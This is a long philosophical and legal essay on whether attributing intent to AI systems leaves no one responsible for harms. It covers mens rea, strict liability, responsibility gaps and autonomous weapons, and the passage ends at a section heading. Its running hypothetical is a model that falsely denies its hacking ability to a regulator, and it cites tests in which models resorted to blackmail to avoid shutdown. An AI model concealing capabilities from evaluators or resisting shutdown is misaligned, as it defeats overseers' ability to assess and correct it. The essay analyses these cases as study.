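# Does attributing intent to AI systems leave no one responsible, or shield the people who build them?

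## What responsibility requires and what it means to attribute intent to a machine

When an AI system causes harm or misleads the people who oversee it, someone usually asks who is responsible. Philosophers ask who is to blame, while lawyers mostly ask who pays or goes to prison. Both have to decide whether the system's own aims affect the answer.

A developer trains a large language model, a system that generates text, and asks a regulator for permission to sell it. The regulator asks the model, in forty different wordings, whether it can find security flaws in banking software and write code that exploits them, and every answer is no. Months later, an outside laboratory shows that the model could do this all along. Nobody at the developer told the model to hide the ability, and the engineers are as surprised as the regulator.

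One worry about such a case is that no person meets the conditions for blame. The engineers neither chose nor expected the answers, and few people think punishing a language model is appropriate. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, traces to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper on learning machines. The opposite worry is that if the regulator writes in its report that the model meant to deceive, the developer can blame the model, although the developer picked the training data, ran the safety tests and decided when to apply.

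### When a person deserves blame

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two further conditions go back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the act must originate in the person, without outside compulsion, and the knowledge condition is that the person must be aware of what they are doing or bringing about. Modern lists differ in detail. For example, the encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection that includes some control over the outcome, an ability to consider the consequences, and a free choice.

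The knowledge and control conditions are both less strict than they sound. A driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule is still responsible for the crash, because drivers ought to know it. Ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have been expected to know better. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of impact, yet most people would hold the driver responsible. The chapter concludes that responsibility does not require control over events once they are under way. The example may not prove that much, since the driver did control the decision to drive, and one could just as well apply the control condition at that earlier moment.

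On either reading, the developer in the regulator's case is not excused just because nobody could steer the model's answers during the interview. Its responsibility depends on what it knew, or should have known, when it put the model forward. The chapter grants that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

Culpability here means deserving blame for what one intended, knew or carelessly ignored. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. A person is accountable when a court, regulator or other body can in practice require them to answer for their conduct. Writers do not always distinguish these terms. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* uses "accountability" almost interchangeably with eligibility for praise or blame.

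Ordinary cases show why these distinctions matter. A stranger drops chewing gum on the pavement and leaves before someone treads in it. The stranger is slightly culpable, but nobody can call them to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the reverse case (torts are civil wrongs, such as careless injury, for which a victim can sue). Neighbours had warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the risk, but made it worse and burned down some cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable, because the law required him to act as a reasonable person would, regardless of his personal limits.

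An accountability gap, where existing law doesn't let anyone be required to answer for what happened, is therefore a separate problem from a responsibility gap. A legislature can close an accountability gap by passing a statute, but it can't close a responsibility gap that way, because a statute can't make someone deserve blame.

### Mens rea, and liability without a culpable mind

Criminal law usually ties punishment to culpability through mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for American states, distinguishes four grades of culpability. The examples below concern a warehouse fire that kills a night guard.

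| Grade | What the Code requires for a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | The owner starts the fire in order to kill the guard |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The owner starts the fire for the insurance money, knowing that the guard has no way out |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The owner sees the wiring spark, thinks of the guard, and puts off the repair to save money |
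| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | The owner never has the wiring checked, and the danger never crosses their mind |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary mistake does not qualify. If a criminal statute does not specify a level of culpability, the Code requires at least recklessness. Under the Code, a person also counts as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they believe it is false. That rule could be important for a developer that saw strong signs that its model was misleading examiners and decided not to investigate further.

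*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that, in this scheme, intent raises the punishment for a given harm and sometimes makes the conduct wrong in the first place. Competition law, for example, often forbids conduct meant to drive other companies out of business, so the same price cut may be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose.

Other forms of liability don't require the person held liable to have had a culpable mind. UBC Wiki's *Strict liability* explains that under this rule the injured party must prove that the defendant's actions caused the damage, but not that the defendant was at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who blast with dynamite have a legal duty not to injure others "full stop", while drivers have a duty not to injure others carelessly. Even the *Model Penal Code* permits liability without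 culpability for the minor offences it calls violations, and for offences under other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship. The standard example is employment. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law quoted by the open casebook platform H2O, an employer is liable when an employee "commits a tort while acting within the scope of employment". The employer can be liable even for acts it had expressly forbidden. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Vicarious Liability*, however, the German Civil Code never adopted strict liability for other people's torts, because the jurists behind it based all of tort law on fault.

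Vicarious liability can make a blameless employer liable, but only if the employee committed a tort. It is an awkward fit for AI because someone must first decide whether a machine can commit one. Strict liability avoids that problem. If a statute imposed it, a regulator could fine a developer for its system's false answers without finding that any person or machine had a guilty mind. Even if there were a responsibility gap, then, someone could still be made to pay for the harm.

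### Three meanings of "the system intended it"

If the regulator writes that the model intended to mislead it, the sentence could be a description that helps predict the model's behaviour, a finding with legal consequences, or a judgement that the model deserves blame.

Attributing intent to a machine as a way of describing its behavior is an example of what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds that this is often useful for language models, but harder than for people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model readily starts playing a role in a situation described to it.

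Researchers have tried to make the description more exact by defining functional intent, which concerns only how behaviour adapts to bring about a result. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy (a rule for acting) over another. This holds if another policy would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed either way. In the invented case, the outcome is the regulator's belief that the model lacks the ability. If truthful answers would serve the model's objective equally well when the regulator was certain to believe this anyway, the model gave the false answers in order to produce that belief. If the model would still favour the false answers, something else explains them, perhaps training data that describe older and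 weaker models.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a scale instead. Evaluators would score a system's purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence from 0 to 4, then average the scores. A hypothetical contract-drafting system that revises clauses on its own initiative scores about 3.0, the fourth of five levels. The scale has not yet been empirically validated. The scores depend on memory, planning depth and access to tools, all of which developers choose, so a high score gives a reason to scrutinize the developer more closely. Chiappetta and Mahari say they do not attribute consciousness, moral agency or legal personhood to the systems they would measure.

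A legal finding of intent, by contrast, triggers a rule. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts use a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for mens rea, much as they already infer a company's intent from its policies and from what its staff collectively know. Its example is a system whose reward function, the measure of success that training optimises, explicitly rewards getting round copyright protections. That would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, but people wrote the reward function, so it is most naturally evidence of their intent. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, defines a goal as what the function encodes and an intention as the human act of choosing that goal and standing behind it. These definitions keep attention on the developer. They do not settle the regulator's case, where nobody chose concealment as a goal, and Hilbert accepts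 that unforeseeable behaviour reduces human responsibility.

Blaming the model would require still more. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blame has a point only if punishment or indignation can affect its target physically or mentally, and that present machines can't be affected in this way. Even a machine that could be affected would not necessarily be responsible, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

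Attributing intent to a machine to predict its behaviour does not entail a legal finding of intent or a moral judgement. A poker program bluffs because misrepresenting its hand wins money. Saying that it bluffs to make opponents fold is accurate and helps them play against it, but nobody concludes that the program deserves resentment. A toddler who hides a biscuit from a parent also has an aim, but very young children are usually considered exempt from blame.

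The step to a legal finding fails for a different reason. A description has no legal effect until a rule gives it one, and the *Model Penal Code* as it stands could not give legal effect to a machine's functional intent. The Code applies to human beings and, where relevant, to corporations and unincorporated associations. It also defines purpose in terms of a *conscious* object, whereas attributing functional intent to a machine does not imply that it is conscious. Legislators could write a rule based on functional intent, but they would also have to choose whom it burdens, and they could choose the developer.

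A serious objection to separating the three so cleanly is that courts never observe a human defendant's mind either. They infer intent from conduct, so the same conduct should prove as much when a machine produces it. But the inference probably works for people because everyone already accepts that adult defendants have the capacities that make them fit to blame. Whether a machine has those capacities is disputed, and goal-directed behaviour alone cannot establish that it does.

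### Why deception depends on an aim

We can establish that a self-driving car hit a cyclist without knowing the car's aims, but we can't establish deception that way, because ordinary definitions of deception include intent. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie need not fool anyone, but deception has to succeed, and it can do so without words. An honest mistake is neither, so a politician who sincerely but wrongly announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. The model's forty false answers might be forty lies or one mistake repeated forty times, and the regulator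 can't determine which from the transcript alone.

Philosophers dispute the details. Thomas Carson and Roy Sorensen hold that one can lie without intending to deceive, as when a frightened witness gives false testimony that no one in court will believe. They still require that the liar not believe the statement. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow that deception can be unintentional, while others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

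AI researchers disagree in a similar way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) counts an agent as deceptive only if it misleads another while itself holding an accurate picture of the facts, and urges caution with mental vocabulary where experiments cannot show both. *AI Deception* (2025) drops intention and asks whether a system's signals systematically induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the system's favour. This is easier to test, but it does not entirely avoid the question of aims, since "in favour" presupposes that some outcome counts as good for the system.

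*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how output alone can mislead an observer. A program flips a coin to decide whether to say it will trade on insider information, and flips a second, independent coin to decide whether to say it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the program selects the falsehood for its effect on anyone.

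Better evidence comes from comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that do not. The regulator could check whether the model also denies harmless abilities it has, or claims abilities it lacks. A model that makes these errors too is probably just bad at describing itself. If it denies only dangerous abilities, and only when the examiner can refuse a licence, the advantage of misleading the examiner is probably part of the cause. Shkolnikov ran experiments on two families of openly downloadable models. In some tests, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism. In others, he found direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a misleading answer.

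Even that evidence doesn't show where the strategy came from. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the plan belongs to whoever wrote the script. A model can likewise reproduce a deceptive pattern from its training data or its instructions. If the regulator established that the model's answers aimed to create a false belief, it would still have to find out whether the developer's training produced that aim, and whether the developer knew or should have known of the risk.

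## How learning machines are said to leave no one responsible

The argument that learning machines leave nobody to blame predates large language models. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in the operating manual what the machine will do, and whoever uses it as described controls it and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something the manual does not cover, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

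Matthias thinks machines that learn upset this arrangement. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can, even in principle, predict what it will do in a given situation.
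3. They often cannot supervise it closely enough to step in either, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or operates where no expert is available.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator controls what the machine does in that situation.
5. So neither of them deserves blame for it.

One of his examples is a set of office tower elevators that learn from passenger traffic where to wait. An elevator leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation. The mistake also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because the system learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to improve.

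Matthias also imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. In another example, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

A fourth example, a program used to look for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, fits the argument less well. Its programmer accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and so knew about these errors in advance. If the programmer is blameless when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis, that is probably because the trade-off was reasonable.

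Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. He considers giving them up unrealistic, since simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration and traffic control. He therefore wants moral practice and legislation to address this gap in responsibility.

None of this requires a machine to intend anything. Matthias declines to discuss whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. The elevator has no wish to strand anybody, and having one would not make its manufacturer's excuse any better or worse. Under Matthias's argument, the developer whose model gave a regulator forty false answers about its hacking ability could not excuse itself by proving that the model aimed to mislead. The developer would have to show that it could neither predict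 nor prevent the answers.

That may be harder for a language model than for an elevator. If the developer fixes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before applying for a licence, the model on sale is the one the developer tested. Matthias would still call it a black box, since he held that the only way to find out what a neural network has learned is to try inputs and watch the outputs. But a developer who finds prediction difficult can run more tests, so has a weaker excuse than one for whom prediction is impossible.

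### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the problem Matthias described, which they call the culpability gap, is only one of several. Their example is a car crash involving a driver, an automated driving system, a carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. Each party may have a legitimate excuse. They point out that this situation predates learning machines, since large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harms for which no individual seems to be to blame.

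The other gaps can exist even if nobody has done anything wrong. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient how the system reached it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a moral accountability gap, in which people become less able to explain their own conduct to one another. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. They cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

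Their last category, the active responsibility gap, concerns duties to prevent harm. They describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy is not her job. Others know their duties but lack the training or independence to carry them out, as when superiors press soldiers to use a new weapon in a certain way.

"Accountability" in these labels means being able to explain oneself, not having to answer to a court or regulator. The regulator could summon the developer's engineers to a hearing, so there would be no accountability gap in the legal sense, but the engineers might still be unable to explain the forty answers. The IT manager has overlooked a duty she ought to have known about, so if her product does harm, she may well deserve blame. A gap in active responsibility can therefore lead to harm without creating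 a culpability gap.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment and often find no one. He calls this a retribution gap. The robots probably lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent. As evidence that people want retribution, he cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even when they say they favour punishment as a deterrent.

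He sets a fairly high bar for punishment, which ordinary negligence does not meet. He gives two reasons why the makers may not be fully to blame. The robot's behaviour may be so far from anything they intended or expected that they are not to blame at all. Or some blame may remain, but be spread so thinly over a large team that no individual's share matches the seriousness of the harm. Insurance funds, strict liability and vicarious liability could compensate the victims, but they would leave the retribution gap open.

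Punishing the robot would not help much. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. People might get some satisfaction from treating robots like this, but they would be fooling themselves about who deserved it. Fining the company may not satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public loudly called for individual bankers to be punished as well as their banks.

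A believer in retribution could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people will still want to punish someone. He expects this mismatch between what people want and what anyone deserves to encourage scapegoating and weaken confidence in the rule of law, while also creating an opportunity for people who favour other approaches to crime. The retribution gap is therefore partly a prediction about psychology. It gives no independent reason to think that makers are blameless, and depends on arguments like Matthias's for that claim.

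### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Critics of Matthias mostly reject the idea that a person must be able to control or predict the particular thing that goes wrong to be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which gives the example of the driver with epilepsy, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The owner cannot know when or where the car might hit a cyclist, but the kinds of accident a car can have are limited and familiar, and the owner ought to know about them. The chapter also argues that an officer who arms a child soldier cannot control what the child does next, yet most people would hold the officer responsible if the child killed civilians.

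These comparisons show that someone can deserve blame for an event they could not predict in detail, but not that the self-driving car's owner does. Foreseeing a kind of harm matters for blame, but the risk must also have been unreasonable to take. Everyone who drives an ordinary car knows that they might hit a cyclist, and we do not usually blame a careful driver for a pure accident. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because the risk was unusually high and he could have stayed at home. Arming a child is wrong even if nothing happens afterwards. The maker of a self-driving car will often know much more about whether the risk is reasonable than its owner, whom the chapter calls the most obvious culprit.

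Matthias anticipates an appeal to general knowledge of risks, and replies in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible. That reply seems too quick, because blame for recklessness has never required certainty about who will be harmed or when. A manufacturer that knew three in every hundred of its elevators would trap people during a fire could not excuse itself by saying it did not know which ones.

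A harder problem is how specific the foreseen kind of harm has to be. "The system might do something bad" is true of nearly every machine, so it can't be enough. "A moving robot might knock over a child" is much more useful, and AIBO's maker could have foreseen that without predicting that the robot would learn to gallop. The regulator's developer is in a similar position, because researchers have published definitions and tests of deception in AI systems. By 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had considered deception.

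The developer also controlled the decision to offer the model for sale. Matthias nearly grants this in another footnote, where he says the elevator manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. But he treats this as separate from responsibility for the elevator's behaviour.

I doubt the two are so separate, and much of the disagreement depends on this.

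Someone who fires a gun into the air controls the shot but not where the bullet lands. If it injures a passer-by, we blame them for the injury as well as for the shooting, because the risk of such an injury made the shot careless. In the same way, someone who releases a machine can be to blame for what it later does as well as for releasing it.

Danaher objects that it would be unfair to treat every release of an autonomous machine as reckless, since we do not treat other useful devices that way and designers could not reasonably expect some of the machines' behaviour. He is right about that, but the critics need only argue that some releases are reckless and that the machine's independence is no excuse in those cases.

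### When everyone took care

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who believe in such gaps. On his definition, a responsibility gap exists only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. He describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders, and she is plainly to blame. People who believe in the gap must either insist that the vehicle's autonomy excuses even her, which is very implausible, or say what sort of careful behaviour it does excuse, which Königs thinks they have not done.

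A defender could answer with a more careful version of the regulator's case. Suppose the developer used the best tests available, paid two outside laboratories to look for hidden abilities, and gave the regulator all the results. Nobody found any hidden abilities. After the model went on sale, a criminal used code it wrote to rob a bank. The criminal is to blame for the robbery, but it is hard to see who is to blame for the false answers that got the model its licence.

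This looks like a responsibility gap, though perhaps not a very troubling one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's reply that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if the risks are as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of them. Matthias himself describes a Mars vehicle that cannot learn and that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. Nobody is to blame for that, and society bears the cost.

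The false answers may still seem different from a collapsing bridge. Königs discusses Himmelreich's definition, on which there is a gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A person can lie to a regulator but can't do what a collapsing bridge does. Königs objects that the comparison is unclear, because the imagined person might also have had an excuse. Even so, the definition may explain why attributing intent makes a gap feel more serious. Once we describe the answers as an attempt to mislead, we expect someone to deserve blame for them, but that expectation isn't evidence that anyone does.

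Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a more practical objection to the comparison with bridges. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about what reasonable care means for AI, including what harm a developer should have foreseen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore argue that saying there is no problem as long as everyone takes reasonable care comes close to assuming the answer. This is a good reason to set standards, but it shows only that we may find it hard to tell who is culpable in the meantime, not that nobody is.

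Königs also questions whether a responsibility gap would be so bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame will make less effort to prevent harm. Königs replies that gaps arise only where people have been careful, so the careless would still face blame, punishment and claims for damages. He also does not think we should cater to the public's wish to see someone suffer.

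His reply about incentives works if investigators can tell careful developers from careless ones. If they can't, a careless developer can make the same excuses as a careful one and often escape blame. *Find the Gap* (2024) raises the related concern that, because so many people contribute to these systems and organisations divide up the work, even the people who could bear responsibility are often out of reach of those who might hold them to it. Such an accountability gap could be serious even if true responsibility gaps were rare and harmless.

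Some philosophers go further than Königs. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that we should welcome some gaps. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates any. Tigard disagrees with people who want to halt AI because of the gap and with people who want to bridge it. He thinks responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) summarises his position as the view that there is nothing to bridge once we are clear about the concepts.

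After an accident, a company can explain what happened, apologise, compensate the victims and change its system before anyone settles whether a particular engineer met the conditions for blame. But flexible practices do not determine what people deserve. If we started blaming chief executives for everything their companies' machines do, the blame would be unfair in some cases. Königs similarly argues, about how to define the responsibility gap, that if it were only a shortcoming in our customs, we could close it by changing them, but most people who worry about it mean that nobody deserves the blame.

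### Hilbert's chain of human intentions

Hilbert, in his article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, starts from the engineering instead. Every machine learning system has an objective function, a measure that training tries to raise or lower, and somebody has to choose it before learning can begin. He argues that this is true even of so-called unsupervised learning, where nobody labels the data. People then make further choices at every later stage, which he divides into five layers:

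| Layer | What people decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system optimises for | Investors and the developer |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, architecture, and feedback on the system's behaviour | The developer |
| 2. Deployment | Purpose, audience, standing instructions and safeguards | The provider or deployer |
| 3. User interaction | Particular requests, including attempts at misuse | The user |
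| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators |

Each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and on what it knew or should have known. Hilbert explains this with dice. A company that makes a one-sided die knows how it will land. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. If a rare run of rolls would cause damage, the maker can calculate how likely it is and warn people. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, and the developer has influenced the odds of each. The developer did not choose the harmful sentence but is answerable for having made such sentences more or less likely. This account treats statistical knowledge better than Matthias's footnote does.

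Responsibility can also shift between the companies that build different layers of a system. Hilbert imagines a chatbot that receives a message about a school shooting and then searches for a map of a particular school and for local gun shops, without raising an alarm. If the company that built the chat interface had removed the memory linking these messages and added no safeguards, he would assign more responsibility to that company than to the developer of the underlying model.

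Hilbert argues that surprising behaviour still results from human choices interacting with the training environment: "the chain is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". Using one AI model to produce the reward signal for another lengthens the chain without breaking it. He cites tests in which over 80% of leading language models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. If a system does something like this in pursuit of a goal that people gave it, he thinks their responsibility for specifying that goal deepens.

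Hilbert allows one exception. The chain would break if a system could rewrite its own objective function and replace its ultimate goals with new ones that nobody could trace to human input. He says no existing machine learning system can do this, and that a future superintelligent system would probably resist such a change because keeping its present goals would help it achieve them.

### Whether choosing an objective means intending the result

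Hilbert argues persuasively that people make important decisions at every stage, but Matthias never denied this. The elevator manufacturer chose to minimise waiting times, and Matthias still thinks it is not to blame for the executive being stranded. There can be a responsibility gap even when people make choices at every stage, unless those choices make someone culpable for the result.

A developer who chooses an objective does not usually intend everything the trained system does to achieve it. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it was nonsense to say you don't intend the means you take to your chosen end. That is plausible when you choose the means yourself. But if you hire someone to remove a wasps' nest and they do it by burning down the shed, you did not intend the fire. In machine learning, the developer can likewise leave the choice of means to training,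 which is largely why it is useful.

One of Hilbert's own examples is a program that selected patients for extra medical care. Its designers had it predict past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care people needed, and it skewed access against Black patients. The designers intended to predict costs, not to create this bias, and Hilbert does not accuse them of malice. They may still have been negligent, because their choice of objective made this kind of error foreseeable. People can spend little on healthcare for reasons other than good health, such as being unable to get care.

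Other objectives reveal much less. Developers initially train most advanced language models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Models that answer honestly and models that mislead their examiners can both start from that objective, so knowing it would hardly help anyone foresee forty false answers. A system can also learn an aim that differs from its objective. A delivery robot trained only in buildings with the loading bay at the north end may learn to go north rather than to find the loading bay. Its developer could discover this by testing the robot in other buildings, but not by reading the objective function.

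Hilbert's grading of responsibility leaves room for this. The maker of the fair die designs it on purpose, but is at most reckless or negligent about a particular harmful roll, depending on what was foreseeable. For liability, Hilbert requires only that people's decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk. Liability therefore depends more on foresight than on intention. If nobody could have foreseen the category and everyone took due care, the harm would still trace back to human choices, but nobody would deserve blame. Matthias's gap remains in those cases, though they are far fewer than he suggested.

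The exception also seems to be in the wrong place. People can fail to foresee what a system will do long before it can rewrite its own goals. And a developer who knowingly released a system that could replace its goals with anything at all would be making an obviously dangerous decision, and would be to blame for it even if nobody could trace the new goals to a person. For the regulator's developer, it matters less who wrote the objective function than whether the developer had reason to suspect the answers were false and could have checked them before applying for the licence.

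## Autonomous weapons and the accountability gap in the law of war

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of what such weapons will do, and that using them would therefore be wrong.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

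Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing will frighten other enemy troops. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors could charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks who could be held responsible in the pilot's place.

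Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. A truly autonomous system will also make choices that its programmers did not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the aircraft is the next candidate for responsibility. Armies already use weapons that miss, and an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for where the shells land. Sparrow thinks this stops being fair once the weapon picks its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine who dies. The last candidate is the machine. Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow doubts anything could count as punishing a machine that cannot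 suffer.

His last premise comes from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight. He argues that even in a justified war, someone must be able to take responsibility for each death, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect. If nobody can, it is wrong to send the weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own initiative but are too young to be fully responsible. The handbook chapter discussed earlier uses the same comparison to show that the officer who arms the child is responsible, which seems the more natural conclusion. Excusing the commander is probably the weakest step in Sparrow's argument.

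That step also depends on attributing something like intent to the aircraft, whereas the manufacturer of Matthias's elevator has an excuse even if the elevator has no aims. Sparrow excuses the commander because the aircraft chose its victims for reasons of its own. But if these "reasons" only describe how the software ranks its options, it is hard to see why they should excuse the commander any more than a stray shell's flight path would.

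The premise about just war is also open to doubt. People die in every war in accidents that are no one's fault, and few of us think one such death makes the war unjust. Sparrow could reply that a weapon that regularly caused such deaths would be much worse than an occasional accident.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, makes a legal version of the argument. The gap it describes is one of accountability, because the question is who could face a court. Human Rights Watch (2016) summarised the case for diplomats. It argued that someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime could presumably go to prison, but that the weapon is more likely to do something unlawful that nobody expected, in which case operators, programmers and manufacturers would all escape liability.

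*Mind the Gap* also considers civil lawsuits. American law largely protects the armed forces and their contractors from being sued over combat, and a family in a war zone would struggle to prove a software defect in a foreign court. A compensation fund could pay such families without proof of fault, but nobody would be held responsible for the deaths. *Mind the Gap* concludes that governments should ban these weapons.

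### One strike under the Rome Statute

Suppose a colonel sends an autonomous drone to patrol forty kilometres of road for six hours and destroy armoured vehicles. It attacks a line of farm lorries carrying families away from the fighting and kills nineteen people. In the army's tests, the drone had mistaken 2% of heavy civilian vehicles for armoured ones.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lists two war crimes that might apply: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under Article 30, the default rule for crimes in the Statute, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

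Much therefore depends on whether recklessness is enough. In the cases of the Congolese militia leaders Jean-Pierre Bemba and Thomas Lubanga, the court's judges read Article 30 as requiring awareness that the result was virtually certain, which excludes someone who merely took a risk. An earlier court, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence could not. It did so in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

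| The colonel's state of mind | Under the Rome Statute | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the families, and used the drone to do it | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wanted to destroy armour, but knew the drone was practically certain to attack the lorries | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Had read the test results, knew that families were using the road, and took the chance | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
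| Never looked at the test results | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The line between the second and third rows is blurry because a small error rate adds up. If the drone's errors are independent of one another, the chance that it attacks at least one farm lorry is about 18% when ten use the road that day and about 98% when two hundred do. With two hundred lorries, a colonel who knew the error rate and the traffic could hardly deny knowing that the drone would hit somebody.

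A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to virtual certainty. The defence would reply that every commander of a long air campaign knows some strikes will hit civilians by mistake, and that prosecutors do not usually treat that knowledge as intent to attack civilians. If judges accepted that reply, the commander would have the same excuse for an autonomous weapon no matter how many times it flew.

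The colonel's own country could also bring charges over the deaths, such as manslaughter or neglect of duty, which often require less than intent. But it would have to be willing to prosecute its own officer, and the United States and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, which could otherwise step in.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

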